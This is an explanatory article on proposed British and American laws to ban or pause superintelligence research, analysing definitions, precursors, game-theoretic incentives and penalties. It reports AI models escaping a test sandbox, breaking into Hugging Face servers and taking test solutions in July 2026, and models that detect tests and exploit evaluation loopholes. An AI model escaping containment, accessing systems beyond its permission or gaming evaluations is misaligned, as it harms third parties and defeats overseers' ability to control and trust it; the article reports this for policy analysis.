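# Legal limits on research toward artificial general intelligence, and the incentives they create

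## What a legal limit on AGI research is

A legal limit on AGI research is a binding rule that forbids, caps or pauses work toward artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability. No country has enacted one. Until recently the idea appeared mainly in open letters, but in September 2026 members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. Such a law has to define what it forbids clearly enough for an inspector to recognise it. Its drafters also have to consider how it would change the incentives of companies and rival states, because if one developer stops, another may continue.

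Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as humans across most cognitive work, such as writing, analysis and programming. Authors set the exact bar differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put it at "all or almost all cognitive tasks" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive work.

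A law may not be able to forbid ASI and leave AGI alone. A reader replying to Mowshowitz (2025), *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, argued that a system that thinks as well as a person and never needs to sleep could outperform people without any further discovery, because more hardware would make it think faster or let its owner run many copies in parallel. If that is right, a ban on ASI that permits AGI comes too late. The sponsors of the American bill have defined its scope both ways. An early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which includes AGI, while the definition they gave when they unveiled the bill has only "exceeds".

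Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it refers to change every few months. Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and also the chips that perform it. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that much calculation, and 30,000 such chips running continuously would take under six weeks.

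### What a law can limit

The simplest law to write bans an outcome, such as building superintelligence. The British bill takes this form and defines the outcome by the harm a system could do. Such a law is hard to apply because, as Bengio and colleagues found, even developers often cannot predict which new capabilities a model will acquire. A company may not know whether a training run will produce a banned system until the run is over.

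A capability limit specifies something a system must not be able to do, such as subvert a shutdown command, which Sanders's office lists among the dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would have to remove. An inspector can in principle test for such a capability, but Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

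Lawmakers can also limit an input to AI research, such as compute, chips or buildings. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. An advantage of limiting inputs is that inspectors can count them before anything dangerous exists. But the amount of an input is only a rough guide to the danger, and it may be becoming a worse one. Developers increasingly improve a model after its initial training, by refining it for particular tasks or letting it calculate for longer before it answers, and a cap on the compute used in initial training does not limit those gains.

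A limit on an activity forbids a kind of research, however much compute the researchers use. The activity usually proposed for such a limit is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. According to Common Dreams, in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the American bill with Sanders, told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

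The mildest limit applies to release. A company may build any model it likes but needs a regulator's approval before customers can use it, much as a drug maker does with a new drug. This restricts neither research nor the models that a company keeps for its own use.

Limits differ in how long they last as well as in what they cover. A ban has no end date, while a pause ends on a set date or when some condition is met. A licence allows the work, but only by those who have permission. One law can contain all three. The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A duty to test is weaker than any of these. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act,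 a 2025 Senate bill, centres on evaluation, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

### From open letters to bills

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to every AI laboratory. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but no pause followed. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who declined to sign, was at first glad that the letter existed but later called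 that reaction a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a different demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no compute threshold or date, and it would allow ordinary AI development to continue. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The institute later counted 134,015 signatories.

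The argument over the Statement was largely about its conditions. Dean Ball, a critic who writes on AI policy, said that a plain "never" would have drawn no objection. He objected to the "until proven safe" clause because it was unclear how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, had assumed that the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's objection is a real problem for any conditional ban, because researchers may have to experiment on systems not far short of superintelligence to show that it is safe, and a cautious regulator would stop those experiments. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition but not of a statute, because a court needs the definitions.

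In July 2026, an accident gave legislators a concrete example to cite. OpenAI was testing how well a group of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could break into computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). It had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in its software. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained solutions to the test.

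The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI wrote that its security team found the anomalous activity, but Forlini, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI employees first noticed signs of it on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models reached outside organisations' systems during tests, and Meta reported one.

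The incident is weak evidence that superintelligence is near or that it would be hostile. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, and the models were pursuing a narrow goal. A Hugging Face engineer who worked on the investigation noted that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the effect. The incident is better evidence about where a limit has to apply. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to it. The incident also happened during a safety evaluation, which is the kind of work a regulator would want companies to do.

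Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a reason for it. A draft of the data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) had already quoted two petitions, the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the British and American efforts as a response to growing fear of systems escaping human control. The American bill went to committee in both chambers, but the White House opposes the whole approach. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause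 and superintelligence ban*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear at the start of December what legislation would result.

Supporters of a limit believe that people could not control a system much more capable than themselves, and that a failure might leave no chance to try again. Some of them work at AI companies. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Supporters do not expect competing companies to stop on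 their own.

Opponents of legal limits argue that a country that slows its own developers falls behind its rivals and misses out on the technology's benefits. Ball adds that only a global body could enforce a worldwide ban, and that such a body would be dangerous because its power would be essentially unchecked.

### Why a developer that fears the technology may still build it

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three kept building AI. A small model shows that people who sincerely fear AI can act this way, so their behaviour doesn't prove they were insincere.

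In an example with illustrative numbers, two developers, A and B, can each build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 6 from ordinary AI products. Superintelligence is worth 20 to whoever gets it first and nothing to the other. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. A developer building alone can take its time and runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. Two developers in a race take fewer precautions, so the risk is 15%, and each has an even chance of getting superintelligence first.

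| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 6, B: 6 | A: −10, B: 8 |
| **A builds** | A: 8, B: −10 | A: −6.5, B: −6.5 |

Building alone has an expected payoff of 8, from a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100. If both build, each expects −6.5, from an 85% chance of an expected gain of 10 and a 15% chance of losing 100. If B holds back, A gets 8 by building and 6 by waiting. If B builds, A gets −6.5 by building and −10 by waiting, because most of the danger is there whatever A does. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B, which leaves them with −6.5 each when they could have had 6. This happens even though both know about the catastrophe and give it full weight.

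The result depends on the numbers. With a prize of 15 instead of 20, building alone is worth only 3.5, so a developer that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. It then needs a way to check that the rival is waiting. If a race pushed the risk above about 18%, A would do better to stay out even when B builds. Much of the disagreement about limits is over which of these situations the leading companies are in.

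A law changes the payoffs in the table. Suppose it lowers the payoff from building by 4. Building then yields 4 if the other developer holds back, compared with 6 for holding back too. If the other developer builds, building yields −10.5, compared with −10 for holding back. Each developer therefore prefers to hold back whatever the other does. The 4 could be a tax or the expected penalty under a ban, such as a fine of 8 with a 50% chance of getting caught.

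If the law applies only to A, though, A holds back and B builds. A's payoff falls from −6.5 to −10, and opponents of a ban in one country object to this loss. But the risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to 10%, which matters to everyone outside the two companies, whose payoffs the table doesn't include.

A legislature can forbid the research or make it more expensive. To forbid it, legislators need a workable definition and a way to catch violators, but they do not have to estimate the harm. If they instead impose a tax or a duty to pay for damage, they must estimate the harm but can avoid deciding exactly where superintelligence begins. A developer with enough money or confidence may pay and carry on. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for both a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause and liability for the harm that AI causes.

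## A British bill that defines superintelligence by the harm it could do

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI wants a British ban as a first step toward an international agreement, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. This is risky because Britain would give up the research before knowing whether any other country would.

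An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a summary, so a full text may not exist yet, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation. The details of Sobel's proposal are in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft from May 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the bill's introduction by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the same definition of superintelligence as the draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Other clauses may have changed between May and September.

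### The definition

Under clause 3, an AI system counts as an ASI system if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their jobs. The definition does not mention the system's own intelligence. An AI system is any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which includes every modern language model.

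The American bill compares systems with human performance instead. Defining ASI by its effect has some advantages. A court does not have to decide how to measure intelligence or which humans to measure it against, and a model that designs catalysts better than any chemist stays legal as long as it gives nobody power over the state. A system that could overpower the army but has never tried is still an ASI system, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by arguing that it behaves well. Unlike the 2025 Statement, the draft would not lift the ban once scientists agree that the technology is safe.

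The word "can" makes the definition hard to apply, because whether a system can subvert the police depends on the police as well as on the system. A model might meet the definition one month and not the next because the government had fixed a weakness in its computers, even though nobody had changed the model. Nobody can directly test whether a model could disable the government, either. An inspector can check in a sealed environment whether it breaks into a copy of a government network, but has to guess the answer from that result.

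The definition is also wider than the name suggests, because it does not require the system to act on its own. An earlier proposal by Sobel and the same group, for a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, did. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously" compromise national security, and that can also escape human oversight and upend international stability. Under the 2026 draft, a hacking tool that criminals direct at every step could qualify if it did enough damage. Such a case may be realistic. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some services offline. Few people would call those tools superintelligent, but a court applying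 clause 3 would have to ask whether they could render part of the government ineffective, and whether the damage to national security was serious.

### Three kinds of precursor

Most of the draft's practical rules concern precursors, because an inspector cannot test for superintelligence itself. Precursors are resources, skills and research goals that the law would restrict because they lead toward superintelligence. The Home Secretary would list them in regulations, and the draft requires that list to include some of them.

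The list of resources must include compute, but the draft sets no cap on it. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers of AI computing capacity, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. Each designated supplier would have to record who its customers are, how much compute they use and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its compute for an offence, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

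The compulsory skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A model has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the steps that matter. Developers would have to take precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes. They would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the model for behaviour that builds a precursor skill, and look for other abilities that might carry over into one. The Home Secretary would first have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions are adequate and no wider than the threat requires, and then review that assessment at least every six months.

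An accelerant is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Automated AI research is the only goal that must be on the list of accelerants. Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue an accelerant intentionally, with the same maximum penalties as for building superintelligence. A company's directors could therefore go to prison because of the purpose of its research, even if the company took every precaution, used little compute and produced no dangerous model.

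### Intent, recklessness and a presumption of risk

A person can commit the main offence, in clause 7, intentionally or recklessly. The intentional form covers work designed to develop an ASI system or make its development easier. Work designed to improve a precursor skill automatically counts as such work. A defendant cannot plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research.

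To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show a substantial risk that the work could lead toward an ASI system. It must also show that the defendant failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would have stopped. Under the draft, the court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in what the system can do.

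ControlAI probably wanted the presumption because without it, a prosecutor would have to prove how close a model had come to something nobody has built, and the defence could always find an expert to say it was not close. But the presumption decides an open scientific question in the state's favour. A model can become noticeably better at persuading people to hand over money and still be nowhere near able to subvert the police. The draft does not state whether a defendant may rebut the presumption with evidence of such a gap. It does allow contrary evidence on a related point, when a court would otherwise treat a developer's breach of the prescribed precautions as proof of recklessness.

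The bill also treats employees as having committed their employer's offence if they are partly responsible for it or take part in the work. To avoid liability, an employee must show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what the work was contributing to and stayed would fail the second requirement.

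### How the state would find out

The draft would allow "challenge inspections". Inspectors could enter the business premises of a regulated supplier or developer without any suspicion of wrongdoing. They could also enter other premises, except private homes, if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. They could copy records and run their own tests on a model, and could forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. This secrecy would not stop a model from detecting that it was being tested, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe.

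A suspension notice, which would work faster than a prosecution, would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop an activity or switch off its machines. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing might contribute to an ASI system. The notice would have to include its grounds and duration. The draft sets no maximum duration and no right of appeal, although a company could presumably ask a court to review the decision. A separate emergency direction could stop a company that has broken no rule, for up to six months at a time, if one of its models is approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill.

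Developers will often learn of a problem before any inspector does, so the Home Secretary would also have to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law. The scheme is meant to let a company that has accidentally produced a dangerous capability report it without fear of being charged, provided it had taken the prescribed measures. Anyone who informs on another offender before coming under investigation would get reduced liability. Competition authorities use similar offers to break up cartels, where each member worries that another will confess first. Whistle-blowers would get anonymous reporting channels, and immunity if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

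The bill's penalties give an executive who has already committed the main offence good reason to destroy the evidence. Obstructing an inspector or destroying records carries at most two years in prison, while the main offence carries up to life. To remove that incentive, the maximum sentence for concealment would have to be much closer to the maximum for the main offence.

These rules apply only to work in the United Kingdom. The draft counts work as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the country, so it would cover a project run from Manchester on rented servers in Norway. Work carried out wholly abroad is not an offence, even if it produces a system that threatens Britain, so a company could continue by moving both its staff and its servers. The draft relies on diplomacy to deal with such work, requiring the Home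 Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

### Three cases

Suppose a British company trains a general model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at hacking. The two skills overlap heavily because finding a flaw to fix takes mostly the same work as finding one to exploit. The company did not design the training to improve hacking, so the intentional offence probably doesn't apply, but recklessness might. The improvement triggers the presumption of substantial risk, and the case then depends on whether the company acted reasonably. It has a good defence if it filtered its data, tested for hacking ability during training and took the other precautions, but it faces a serious risk of conviction if it skipped one that bears on hacking.

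The ban's effect therefore depends on the precautions, which the draft leaves to the Home Secretary to write. Their stated purpose is to avoid material improvements in precursor skills, including gains that carry over from other abilities. A strict reading of that purpose could stop most progress in AI programming. A lenient Home Secretary could instead write rules that every large developer already follows, so the offence would rarely apply to them. Parliament would be voting for a ban without knowing how strict it would be.

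A company that improves a model's hacking for defensive reasons is in a worse legal position than one that does so by accident. Security firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A firm that trained an AI model to do this on its own would be doing work designed to improve a precursor skill, and the benefit to its clients would be no defence. Safety testers have a similar worry, because a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's July experiment, which made models more willing to hack, improved the skill. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government's AI Security Institute would need to be careful about how it tests models.

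For the second case, suppose two university researchers write a program that designs small neural networks, trains each one briefly, and uses the results to choose the next design. They run it on a single computer and publish the method in a paper. The draft counts generating and refining network designs as automated AI research, regardless of the amount of compute used, and it doesn't exempt universities or small experiments.

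Whether the researchers have committed an offence depends on whether the program acted with what the draft calls "material autonomy". A system does so if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human specified or approved them before each material stage. (The test cross-refers to its own subsection, a drafting slip.) The program clearly influences the designs. The researchers approved the general method, but they did not approve the four-hundredth network before the program trained it. They have therefore broken the law if each network is a material stage, but not if the whole search is one stage. They could also argue that the program does too little of the research to be doing it "to a substantial extent", which the draft does not define.

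A jury seems very unlikely to send the researchers to prison for life. But a university's lawyers would read the clause first, and the safe advice would be to study something else. The harm from a vague offence is mostly that people abandon research, including legal research, without anyone prosecuting them. A paper that only measures how well existing agents do research looks safe, since its authors are not trying to enable anything. Whether the state may punish publication at all is a separate free speech question.

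The third case is presumably the one ControlAI had in mind. A laboratory in London uses hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to improve its next model. Governments now expect something close to this. Burnham believes that AI development may soon involve little or no human work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Suppose the agents finish about half their tasks without help and people do the rest.

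The test concerns who decides, so that proportion alone cannot show whether a laboratory is committing an offence. An agent can do nearly all the work without deciding anything important. If a researcher tells an agent to train a model at five named settings and report the results, a human has specified the method, and the agent has no material autonomy however long it works. If the researcher only tells it to make training 10% cheaper, and the agent thinks of forty ideas, tries them and builds the best into the next training run, the agent has determined the method and nobody approved it beforehand. The second arrangement is an offence if it makes up a substantial part of the laboratory's research. The share of tasks that agents finish matters only to whether that part is substantial, so a laboratory with a lower share could be committing an offence when one with a higher share is not.

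The laboratory could also easily avoid the rule by having each agent write a plan and wait for a person to approve it. A researcher who spends three minutes on each plan can approve 100 of them in five hours, so the rule would barely slow the laboratory, and the researcher may well stop reading the plans after the first week. The draft anticipates this problem in its clause on precursor skills, which disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on accelerants has no equivalent wording, so a court would have to decide for itself whether perfunctory approval counts. Adding the phrase to that clause would help, but an inspector would still have to judge how carefully somebody had read a plan.

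### Whether the penalties would deter

A standard economic model of crime treats the offender as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. A penalty deters when the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the offence:

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance of conviction, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. A penalty of £100 with a one-in-four chance of conviction deters someone who would gain £20 but not someone who would gain £30.

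The maximum fine in the draft is £18 million or 10% of the offender's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a firm with a turnover of £20 billion, that is £2 billion. The court can add up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover, about £2.7 million, for each day the offence continues. Suppose the firm expects to gain £10 billion from a banned system. The fine alone cannot deter it, because even certain conviction would leave it with £8 billion. The daily fines add at most £1 billion a year, so the firm would have to continue offending for eight years before the total reached the gain.

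On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of the model, its training data, its code, any copies and the hardware used for it, and then their destruction unless they are needed as evidence. This changes the calculation a good deal, because a convicted firm loses the gain as well as the fine, and *F* becomes the total of everything the firm loses on conviction.

| What conviction costs the firm | Total | Chance of conviction needed to deter |
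|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | £2 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine and half the gain | £7 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine and the whole gain | £12 billion | Above 83% |
| Fine, whole gain and £3 billion of hardware | £15 billion | Above 67% |

In the second row, the firm has already earned half its £10 billion by the time the court reaches a verdict. Prosecutions of large companies take years, so this may be the usual case. The suspension notice then matters more than the fine, because it can stop the firm from earning anything before the verdict. A copy of the model on a foreign server would also weaken the penalty, because a British court might be unable to reach it.

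A conviction rate of 83% may be less unrealistic than it sounds, because large projects are hard to keep secret. If 200 people know about one, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. Not every report leads to a conviction, and colleagues who share a belief in the project don't act independently. Even so, the protections for whistle-blowers may deter violations more than a larger fine would.

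The threat of life imprisonment falls on individuals rather than on the firm's finances. For a director who would personally make £50 million from the project and would not accept a life sentence for less than £1 billion, the risk outweighs the reward once the chance of conviction exceeds 5%. Junior engineers have less to gain and are also liable under the draft, so the firm might struggle to staff the project. Life imprisonment is probably the bill's strongest deterrent, but it depends on prosecutors being willing to use it, which seems more likely for a secret attempt to build superintelligence than for a model that became good at hacking by accident. It would also do less to stop someone who sincerely believes the system will cure most diseases, because money is a small part of what they expect to gain.

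The fines would be light for two kinds of company. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales would face a maximum fine of £18 million, plus daily fines close to zero. A multinational could put its British research in a subsidiary with little revenue, because the draft refers to the turnover of the "person" convicted and doesn't mention the rest of a corporate group. To seek a larger fine, prosecutors would have to convict the parent as well. They could do so because the draft covers anyone who directs or materially influences work in Britain from elsewhere.

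### The government's refusal

The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Burnham, asking him to back the ban and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government still said the bill was not the right approach.

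Without the government's help, the bill had little chance of passing. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which mainly gives backbench MPs a short speech at a busy time of day, as the Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* explains. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays in each session, about 65 hours, for bills from MPs who are not ministers, and the first seven give priority to MPs who won a ballot, according to the Hansard Society (2024). When time runs out, members can postpone the remaining bills by calling "Object". This happened to one bill after another on one of these Fridays, as the Commons record in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows.

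Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists other MPs' bills in the first four places on that day's agenda. The top one, on second homes, stalled, and it is unclear whether the Commons reached Sobel's.

On 30 November Burnham sounded closer to Sobel than the refusal in September had suggested. The prime minister told the Commons Liaison Committee that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The bill's clause on accelerants would ban automated research of that kind. Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. These four guardrails do not include a ban on superintelligence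 or on automated research. Burnham hopes that G20 countries will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

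## An American bill that pairs a permanent ban with a pause

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, twenty days after announcing it. Unlike Sobel's proposal, the bill defines the AI it would ban mainly by comparison with people, but it also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause work on less capable models until a new regulator is ready to supervise that work.

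### The ban, the pause and the penalties

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The largest training runs in 2025 probably used at least ten times that much compute. About 3,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier could finish a 10²⁵-operation run in under six weeks, at a cost of about $5.6 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Many start-ups could afford that, so the pause would reach well beyond the "handful of Big Tech CEOs" whom Sanders criticises.

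The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The OpenAI prototype that escaped in July had not been released, so only the plan requirement would have applied to it.

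Individuals who break the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Under the deterrence formula applied to the British fines, a company worth $300 billion that expected to gain $60 billion from a violation would hold back if it thought the chance of dissolution was above 20%.

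Even if the company expected a conviction, it might reasonably think the chance of being dissolved was much lower than that. Dissolving a large AI company would cut off its customers and wipe out its shareholders, many of them pension funds, so a government might well decide against it. The engineers would also still know how to build the model, and a competitor could hire them. Prison is probably the more believable threat, and it is the only serious one for a start-up with few assets.

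### Comparing a machine with people

The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published on 3 September defined a system as superintelligent if it could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Under the bill as introduced, according to Stan, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. Both definitions leave open which humans to compare it with.

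That omission matters a great deal. Suppose an examiner lists 100 kinds of cognitive work and tests a model on all of them.

| Compared with | Model is better | About equal | Model is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| A typical professional in each field | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| The best expert in each field | 8 | 12 | 80 |

Under the "match or exceed" wording, the model is superintelligent by comparison with an average adult (90 of 100 domains) or a professional (65 of 100). It might also qualify by comparison with the best experts, because a court could call 20 domains a broad range. Under the "exceeds" wording, it qualifies only by comparison with an average adult. The result also depends on the examiner's list, because a model that is good at programming scores much higher if each programming language counts as a separate domain.

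The best models of late 2026 very probably meet the "match or exceed" wording. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Brockman had a product to promote and could have been exaggerating, but Astra could still have been illegal under the bill, because the summary required only a broad range of tasks, which is a lower standard than AGI.

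The "exceeds" wording is harder to apply to current models because the result depends on whom they are compared with. They write, translate and program better than most adults, few of whom can program at all, so a court that used the average adult as its standard could well decide that superintelligence already exists. It probably would not if it used professionals, because a model that does accounting about as well as an accountant has not exceeded one. Naming the comparison group would therefore have clarified the definition more than changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" did.

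Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could train a model to refuse certain tasks and then argue that the model cannot perform them. Refusals are easy to remove, as OpenAI showed when it made its models more willing to hack for the July test.

Parts of the 3 September wording closely resemble an older bill, S. 2938, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the full text. Under S. 2938, a system counts as superintelligence only if it matches or exceeds humans across most domains, can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could defeat human control. The Sanders summary made human-level performance sufficient by itself, which made the definition much wider.

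S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence, however. Its requirements apply to developers of "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company can apply that definition by counting operations, without comparing the system with people. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company that refused could not release its system. But the bill does not require the system to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could still sell a model that did badly in all of them.

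The testing programme is meant to inform later laws. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which could include nationalising its development. S. 2938 sets a clearer boundary than the Sanders–Casar bill but imposes a weaker rule.

### Traits that today's models may already have

The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence may matter less than its separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill, now numbered S. 5493, uses that term for any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include hacking, deceiving humans, self-modification, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and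 the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of these traits, even if the system is used only inside the company.

The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes current models as able to get around restrictions to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing systems. That seems right on a literal reading. The trait of deceiving humans covers even more systems, since any chatbot that can play a bluffing game has it.

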